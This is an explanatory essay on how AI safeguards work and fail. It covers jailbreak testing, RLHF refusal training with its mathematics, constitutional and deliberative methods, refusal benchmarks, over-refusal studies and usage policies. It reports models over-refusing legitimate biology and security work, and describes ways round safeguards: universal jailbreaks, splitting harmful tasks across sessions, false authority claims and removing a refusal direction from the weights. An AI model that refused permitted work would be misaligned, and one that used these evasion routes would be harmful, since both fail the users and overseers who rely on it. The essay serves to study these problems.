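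In July 2026, OpenAI reported on the institute's cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its classifiers, so an outside attacker would presumably need longer. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 7 hours, which was for biology.

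OpenAI's own measurements also show weaker protection in cybersecurity. On a deliberately difficult test set, its filters caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The set included borderline and invented conversations, so these rates don't measure the share of harmful requests the filters catch in everyday use.

### Patching after release

When a provider learns of a jailbreak, it can change the filter on its server, and the change applies to every user's next request. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, an attacker could complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards. After OpenAI's changes, an attacker using that jailbreak could complete none of them.

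OpenAI also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Patches usually seem to block known attacks but give much less assurance against new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a more capable model in September, reports that old jailbreaks no longer worked in its tests, but that new searches had found others. OpenAI says it has addressed those as well.

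Patching therefore continues as long as the model is in service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promises a team that responds to new findings around the clock. But the provider has to know about a jailbreak before it can respond, and someone who finds one privately has good reason not to report it.

### Harm that one conversation doesn't show

A filter can miss a harmful project if a person divides it into parts that are each permissible and combines the results afterwards. OpenAI's analysis of the risks from Astra includes people who combine permitted steps across several sessions, accounts, products and tools. A filter that checks one exchange at a time could classify every step correctly and still not detect the project.

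Reading more of the account's history helps with this, and OpenAI does so for users it considers high-risk. But this reduces users' privacy, and it works only for activity that the provider can link together. If someone does half the work with another company's model, neither provider has the whole record.

Other relevant facts, such as the security tester's contract with the system's owner, never appear in the text. The criminal can claim to have a contract too, and if the filter gives weight to such claims, the criminal can get past it by adding a sentence. If the filter ignores them, mentioning the real contract doesn't help the tester.

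A dual-use request is one with both legitimate and harmful uses. If a security tester and a criminal make such a request in the same words, no classifier can tell them apart. The provider has to give both the same answer or use identity checks and eligibility rules.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how much a user's account can affect what the model produces. Under the ordinary safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that an attacker could use a vulnerability. Under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For tasks that simulated attacks to test a system's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These numbers reflect the model's trained refusals as well as the filters. OpenAI blocks nearly all such work for the general public, including honest testers it hasn't vetted, and allows most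 of it for vetted users.

OpenAI lists compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for. Before Astra's release, it also warned that the extra checks might slow or stop defensive security work, and sometimes tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

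## RLHF-based refusals: how a model is trained to decline

A filter stops an answer that the main model would otherwise give. Developers also train the main model to decline some requests, so that it refuses a criminal who asks for attack code even if no filter is running.

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Training a model to refuse is part of turning it into an assistant.

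### Examples, rankings and a reward model

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, people write good answers to a set of requests, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those answers. A developer who wants refusals includes harmful requests in the set, with answers that decline them.

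When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its raters put helpfulness first, and the finished model usually followed an instruction even if the result could do harm. A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used much the same method to train a model to be harmless as well as helpful (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

In the second step, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. For the attack code, a rater might put a short, polite refusal first, a refusal with a lecture second and the working code last.

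The rankings also have to include harmless requests for which raters rank a refusal last. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first model trained on human safety data achieved a perfect safety score by refusing every request in the test set, including the legitimate ones. The data had too few examples of raters marking down unnecessary refusals.

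The developer then fits a reward model to the rankings. This is a second model that reads a request and an answer and produces a score. A common way to connect scores with people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the request, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. P depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, and 88% if A is a refusal that scores +1 and B is the attack code, which scores −1. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made.

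Those choices are not very consistent. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model can at best learn a blend of their opinions.

### Optimising against the reward

In the third step, the model answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that the reward model is only reliable on answers like those that people ranked. If the main model drifts too far from its starting point, it may find strange answers that score well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective in this form:

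maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

- π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to request x.
- π_ref is the starting model, usually the one from the first step, which stays fixed.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y.
- E is the average over requests x in the training set and answers y that π produces.
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.
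- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. For each request it is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that π produces, and the objective averages this over requests.

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. It grows when π often gives answers that π_ref rarely gave.

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model, π*, satisfies

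π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the same difference in reward has a larger effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request for attack code 10% of the time and complies the other 90%. The reward is +1 for refusing and −1 for complying. With β at 0.5, refusing gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.739, and complying gets 0.9 × exp(−2), or 0.122. The share of refusals is then 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.122), about 86%.

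| | Odds of refusing multiplied by | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10% | 90% |
| β = 0.5 | about 55 | about 86% | about 14% |
| β = 0.25 | about 2,980 | about 99.7% | about 0.3% |

At β = 0.5, the best model refuses 86% of the time. Always refusing would earn more reward, but the penalty would be larger because the model would move further from the original, which refused 10% of the time. It would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5 × log(10), or 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The 86% model's total is higher, at about −0.08, because its smaller penalty more than makes up for its lower reward.

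Even at β = 0.25, a service that received this request 10,000 times would comply about 30 times. A smaller β or a larger reward would reduce that number, but neither can bring it to zero, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. An answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible afterwards.

Developers often use a much weaker penalty than the one in this example. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports experiments with β at 0.05, and at 0.0325 with larger reward models. With the example's invented rewards, a β of 0.05 would make compliance too rare for anyone to ever see, but real models comply with harmful requests far more often.

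One reason is that real training stops before it reaches the exact solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a chosen distance. Further drift also brings smaller gains in reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times as much divergence.

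I think the more important reason is that rewards depend on the request.

A reward model may give the refusal and the attack code the same score when the request is worded unusually. The two exponentials then cancel, and the exact solution refuses that wording only 10% of the time, as the starting model did. In real training, though, all requests share the same weights, so what the model learns from one wording partly carries over to others. How far it carries over largely determines how well refusals withstand jailbreaks.

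### What the training leaves in place

The reward applies to the answers the model gives, and the penalty pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. Neither part of the objective deletes the knowledge behind an answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the same mathematics describes updating a prior belief on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe the task as selecting desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities.

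Developers also work to keep general knowledge intact. Reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in more of the original kind of training text, which recovered most of the loss. In the experiments by Mu and colleagues, a model with safety training scored 74.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 75.9% for one trained only to be helpful. Such tests don't include requests for attack code, so they are indirect evidence that a model can still write it. The ease with which fine-tuning removes refusals from downloaded weights is more direct evidence.

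### Constitutional AI

Later methods mostly keep the optimisation but change the source of the reward. One problem with human ratings was that raters rewarded Anthropic's early assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, and after one objectionable question the model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Another was that no one could work out from tens of thousands of individual ratings what the developer had wanted.

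In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human ratings of harmlessness with ratings by a model that follows written principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer. After four rounds of this for each request, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

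That model then wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these choices with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran the reinforcement learning as before.

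The resulting models were almost never evasive and instead explained their objections. Paid testers found them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of harm. Some of this advantage probably arose because the testers had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were harmless, while the people who gave the older ratings did not. Too much training also led to harsh replies and stock reassurances that the user was "valued".

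### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the rating model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, broke the desired behaviour into small statements that are either true or false, for example that the answer contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language. A model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the results go straight into the reward:

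total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of these estimates or a combination of them, each w is its weight, and N is the number of φ terms, about 20 for each type of response. The researchers needed only 518 answers labelled by hand, and fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. When the policy changes, the developer can therefore edit the rules instead of paying people to rate thousands of answers again.

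The rule-based model's main gain over a model trained on human safety ratings was fewer needless refusals. According to human evaluators, the model trained on human ratings gave no unsafe answers but complied with only 84.7% of legitimate requests. The rule-based model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and complied with 97.0% of legitimate requests, which raised a combined score for the two goals from 91.7 to 97.1. The evaluators were members of the research team but didn't know which model had written each answer. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, the model trained on human ratings was still safer, at 99.8% against 96.0%. Whether the rules were an improvement therefore depends on how much a developer minds refusing legitimate users.

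### Deliberative alignment

In all the methods so far, the model has to infer the rules from examples and scores, because it never reads the rules themselves during training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It adds the relevant part of its safety policy to each request, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy and then an answer. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being given it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning,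 using rewards from a model that is given the policy.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google. This is a stronger result than improving on one measure at the expense of the other. But o1 was also more capable and reasoned before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from teaching it the policy.

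Other researchers have since adapted the method to smaller models. *STAR-1* (2025), for instance, drew its rules partly from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies weaker models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and attributes their remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model. This fits the formula above, which always includes the starting model's probabilities. Researchers are still studying how much written reasoning improves safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites several findings that safety training can be surprisingly shallow.

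### Safe completions

Even a model trained well on the policy may still have to guess what the user wants. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 model answering a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 refused the same question when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although the information was equally dangerous both times.

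Their alternative is to judge the content of the answer. The model first learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

reward = h × s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose working attack code scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the type of flaw and how to check whether a system has the fix might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The last answer wins, although it doesn't contain what the user asked for.

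The one case where the user's intent still matters is when they state a plan to cause harm. OpenAI's policy is then for the model to decline to give even general information that it would give to others.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, the new method made answers to dual-use requests safer and kept safety about the same on other requests, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so adding safety advice or a lawful alternative is enough to raise the score.

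When the models failed, the failures tended to be less serious. On biological risks, 14.7% of unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but the controlled comparison showed a similar shift on the wider set of prompts.

Safe completions only partly help the security tester. A general explanation is more useful than an apology, but it doesn't provide the working code a tester may need to convince a client.

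### What developers report using in 2026

OpenAI adopted safe completions for all of its GPT-5 models in August 2025. It lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among GPT-5.6's training data, so people still contribute directly. OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for making GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has continued to revise the constitution, according to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. The current constitution includes hard constraints, which the model must follow even if it judges them unethical. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first of its models to criticise that rule, so training a model on rules evidently doesn't guarantee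 that it will endorse them.

Research has also moved further away from refusals that offer no explanation or constructive alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to add both without changing what a model will and won't do.

"RLHF-based" has become a loose label for this kind of training. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the wider set of techniques developers apply after a model's main training on text. Constitutional AI removes human feedback from the ratings of harm. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, removes the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, but keeps the same penalised objective. People still decide what a model should decline, but they now do much of that work by writing rules for other models to apply.

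## RLHF-based refusals: what they stop and what they miss

Refusal training doesn't remove a model's knowledge, so a model that refuses to write attack code can usually still write it. It may do so if the user rewords the request or gives a different reason, or if someone alters the model's weights. A small model that never learned how software vulnerabilities work is no use to a criminal, however the criminal asks.

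Adam Hadley, who directs the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability from its "disposition" in *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Capability sets the upper limit of what the model could contribute to an attack, and disposition determines how much of that a user gets. Hadley expects all leading models to acquire dangerous knowledge eventually, because a system that can reason like a chemist will also understand explosives. Safety would then depend less on a model's knowledge and more on what it will write for users.

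Changing only the reason given for a request can help show whether a model refused because it was unwilling. A model that lacks the knowledge should fail whichever reason is given.

### The same request with a different reason

Tech Against Terrorism tested how models respond to terrorism-related requests in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. Each was a single question in English, with no follow-up or jailbreak. The testers wrote each request in three versions, one stating a harmful purpose, one stating no particular purpose and one saying that the user was a researcher.

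The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models complied 17% of the time when the prompt stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when it requested the same technical content but mentioned research instead. So in at least a quarter of cases, a stated harmful purpose led a model to withhold content that it would have written if the prompt had mentioned research.

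Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, since real users can argue or try again. That is fair for any particular model, but the averages don't describe the models most people use, because two of the 27 models had been modified to remove their refusals. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, excluding them would raise the share of full refusals from 57% to about 61%.

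The safety ranking did not follow how the models were released. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax. Apart from the stripped versions, the two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Anthropic's filters may partly explain Claude's rank, but Falcon3's rank suggests that a developer can train fairly dependable refusals into a model that anyone can download.

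Counting refusals is an unreliable way to measure safety when models give a warning and then provide the content anyway. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of counting refusals on 7,664 test prompts. A simple check for refusal phrases at the start of the answer found that GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of them. Two AI judges that read the answers found only 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the simple check found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%, because that model declines in a more conversational style. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot, states that "A refusal rate is not a safety rating." The amount of harm the remaining answers could do matters more.

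### Malicious questions and unlabelled tasks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, found that a model's refusals can also depend on whether a request looks like it is for help with a crime. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models for the US government. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

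In one test, the evaluators sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the evaluators added publicly known jailbreaks. In another test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps instead of answering a single question. For each of ten tasks, the evaluators gave it a vulnerable version of the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. They asked it to build the most powerful exploit it could, and it never refused.

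This second test closely resembles the example of the security tester and the two criminals. Nothing in the tasks indicated a crime, and a tester could legitimately set them, so it would be wrong to count all ten as failures. But a criminal could set them too, and refusals that depend on the user stating a malicious purpose mainly stop criminals who state one.

Agents may make this problem worse. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusals tuned to the surface of a request block some harmless actions and miss dangerous ones that lack the expected cues. Many of the steps in building an exploit, such as running a program and reading its crash report, are also routine in software development. Besides GLM-5.2, another example is Moonshot's Kimi K3. Hadley cites a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development.

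CAISI also reports that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. The gap therefore reflects both refusal training and filters, in unknown proportions. Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results.

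The arrangement does have one advantage, which is that GLM-5.2's refusals of the malicious requests can only have come from its weights.

### Competing aims and unexpected questions

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still use both. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a request can make these aims conflict. Hadley attributes the 17% and 42% to this conflict, because the model is supposed to help legitimate researchers and refuse malicious users, and mentioning research strengthens the case for helping.

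The second reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far more text than its safety training uses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it contains. The model can then understand a request without recognising that it should decline it.

The pilot's results by subject fit this explanation. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection), planning by agents and autonomous operations. Hadley concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

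Uneven coverage can also be deliberate, though. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. A developer may well want its model to answer many requests for advice, since tips on avoiding surveillance, for example, are useful to journalists as well as terrorists. Deliberate choice doesn't explain uneven coverage of improvised chemical weapons, where gaps in training seem much more likely.

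### Where a refusal comes from inside the model

A third explanation is that refusal depends on very little of the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each one depended on a single feature of the model's internal activity. When they removed that feature, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their other abilities changed little. This is very direct evidence that the models had been able to answer the requests they refused. Strengthening the feature made the models refuse harmless requests as well. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

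Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, that different kinds of refusal correspond to different internal features that share a core. Strengthening any of these features had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of feature mostly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more context.

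Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research in which models still represented a request as harmful internally after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. This separation might explain why some models in the pilot warned about a request and then fulfilled it. This is a guess, because the pilot graded only the text of the answers.

Safety training may also act mainly on the first few words of an answer, an idea Jordan mentions in reviewing earlier research. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so an answer that begins by refusing or helping will usually continue that way. If training has changed the opening much more than the rest, little remains to stop the model later. The 15% of responses that began with a warning show that even a cautious opening doesn't determine the rest of the answer.

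These explanations are compatible. The first two concern what the developer rewarded and which examples it used, so better training data should help. But if refusal occupies only a small part of the network, more examples of the same kind may leave it just as easy to disable. According to Hadley, nobody yet knows how to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the model's abilities.

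### Refusing legitimate users

Over-refusal means declining or blocking a legitimate request. Developers have largely solved the easy cases. Jordan sent public test prompts to six models in August 2026 and counted the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the providers' filters. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused. XSTest and FalseReject contain harmless prompts that can look unsafe, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

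| Model | XSTest (harmless, older) | FalseReject (harmless, newer and harder) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful prompts than the other models did, but also more harmless ones. That trade-off is expected, but it varies between models. Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer harmless prompts than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini did, and still refused most of the harmful ones.

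The last column's 59.7% for Opus 5 excludes the 34.6% of HarmBench prompts that Anthropic's filter blocked, which bring the total to 94.3%. A model that doesn't refuse may also have given a harmless partial answer, as OpenAI trains its recent models to do. Filters also caused much of the over-refusal. Across all 7,664 prompts, the filter blocked 794 and Opus 5 itself refused 790. Of the filter's blocks, 517 were on prompts that the test sets label as harmless.

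Over-refusal now depends heavily on the subject. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of ordinary medical questions in nine languages. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 requests for help with protein design to 19 models, all framed as legitimate research. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the protein involved, from ordinary human proteins to those of tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

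Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of these but 81.7% of the requests in the riskiest group, so a model can refuse most requests about dangerous proteins and still answer most requests about ordinary ones. Opus 4.5, two versions before Opus 4.7, already refused every request in the riskiest group but only 32.9% of those about human proteins, so almost all of Opus 4.7's additional refusals were for harmless work.

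Those results describe the whole service, not just the model's training. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter or a few standard templates.

Security workers have a similar problem. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a US competition. Models refused 12.2% of them, although every request was legitimate. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means configuring a system to make it harder to attack. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests.

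The three models in that study date from 2024. The researchers identified refusals partly by their wording, which can lead to miscounts, and they also counted vague answers as refusals. The overall rate may therefore be a poor guide to current models. The pattern is harder to dismiss, because defenders still need the vocabulary of attacks to discuss them.

Some over-refusal has nothing to do with dangerous knowledge. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed for justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In most responses they discussed the reasons against the rule, but they often refused anyway.

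### When the model can't check who is asking

Better training can reduce many of these errors, but when a security tester and a criminal send the same words, a model can't tell them apart any better than a filter can. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that relevant facts about the user, such as their current abilities, are often impossible to deduce from a single prompt.

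Models still guess whether a user is malicious. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) changed a model's internal estimate of this, and its refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. The model's refusals therefore depended partly on its impression of the user.

A user's own claims are a poor basis for that impression. In the terrorism pilot, claiming to be a researcher made models more likely to comply. In the defence competition, models refused 21.8% of requests in which users claimed to be authorised and 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims seem to have caused many of the refusals. The two studies used different models and subjects, so they don't contradict each other. As with filters, believing such claims helps anyone prepared to lie. Treating them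 as suspicious is worse for honest users than ignoring them, because it penalises people for telling the truth.

A little arithmetic shows what the developer has to decide. Suppose that a share p of the people who send a particular request intend harm. Answering brings an average benefit B to each legitimate user and causes an average harm H through each malicious one, counting only harm that the malicious user couldn't have done without the answer. Answering is better on balance if

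(1 − p) × B > p × H

If 1 in 100 senders is malicious, answering is better unless the harm from one criminal exceeds 99 times the benefit to one tester. That favours answering a request that could lead to minor vandalism and refusing one that could lead to mass deaths. Attack code for a known vulnerability falls between these, and the developer doesn't know precisely what share of senders are malicious or how much harm one could do. Either policy treats one group wrongly, by giving the code to the one criminal or withholding it from the 99 testers.

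Giving everyone a general answer, as OpenAI does with safe completions, makes both mistakes smaller, but it is less safe than it sounds. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. General answers to the ambiguous versions were often unsafe, because they could reveal a system's weak points without giving instructions. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were much less likely to cause problems.

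Rewording an ambiguous request could also change whether a model's answer was safe. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for helpfulness only when an answer is safe, the best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56. A score of 1 isn't realistic, since models can safely give little help with malicious requests, but the average of 0.42 across all models suggests they could improve a lot.

### What refusals do well

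Trained refusals are good at stopping people who ask openly for something harmful. Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of the HarmBench prompts, and Jordan recorded almost no filter activity for that model, so nearly all of the refusals came from its training. Somebody who asks on impulse and gives up after one refusal doesn't get the answer. Refusals can therefore be worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat them, though benchmarks don't measure how many people give up this easily.

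Refusals also work without the user having an account or the provider knowing who they are. The provider doesn't need to store the conversation or pay people to review it. Once training is complete, a refusal needs no second model to check the request, and it is usually shorter than the answer would have been. The main continuing drawback is over-refusal, which affects legitimate users.

Finally, refusals travel with the model, which is why GLM-5.2 still declined most of the openly malicious requests on CAISI's own machines.

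However, a model carries only the refusals its developer trained into it, and some developers train in very few. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and sent each prompt to each model five times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

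## Usage policies: rules, contracts and enforcement

Meta's rules for its Llama models forbid weapons-related uses, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever refused the biology prompts it was given. Writing a rule doesn't train a model to follow it. A usage policy applies to the person making the request, who needs some reason to obey it.

### Rules for the user

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) defines a usage policy, or acceptable use policy, as one that is legally binding. Developers make the policy binding by including it in their terms of service or the model's licence.

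A model specification, by contrast, contains instructions for the model. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's constitution serves a similar purpose. Model specifications and usage policies overlap because developers often use RLHF to discourage outputs that their usage policies forbid. But many developers also train their models to be polite, although a user who gets a rude answer hasn't broken any rule. A user can also break the rules when the model behaves as its developer intended, for instance by asking for an essay and publishing it under someone else's name without permission.

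Filters enforce parts of a policy, but not perfectly. Someone who gets past a filter has still broken the rule, and the provider can close the account if it finds out. A filter may also block a security tester whose work the rules allow.

Unlike usage policies, laws bind people whether or not they have agreed to them, and the police and courts enforce them. The two overlap, since all 30 policies in Klyman's study prohibit illegal content. But a provider can also forbid lawful activities, such as political campaigning, and only the provider will enforce those rules.

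Some governments regulate usage policies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman notes that it doesn't require providers to enforce them. China's rules of July 2023, by contrast, require providers to act against illegal use, with measures that include warnings and suspensions.

### Thirty developers and 127 restrictions

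Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main models. He read each policy line by line and recorded every distinct use it prohibited, which produced a list of 127 restrictions.

The policies varied in which uses they prohibited and how many. The most common restrictions, on misinformation and harassment, each appeared in 26 policies. Twenty-one named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children, nine named political content, and seven named weapons or surveillance. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's listed 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, listed six.

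These counts measure how explicit a policy is, not how strict it is. The nine policies that didn't name child abuse material still prohibited it, because they prohibited anything illegal. The omissions matter more for lawful uses, which a general ban on illegal content doesn't cover.

Developers that released their weights listed slightly more prohibited uses on average than those that didn't, 24.5 against 20. With so few developers and so much variation among them, the difference could easily be due to chance. Klyman suggests one possible explanation, that a developer has less to lose by announcing a ban it can't enforce.

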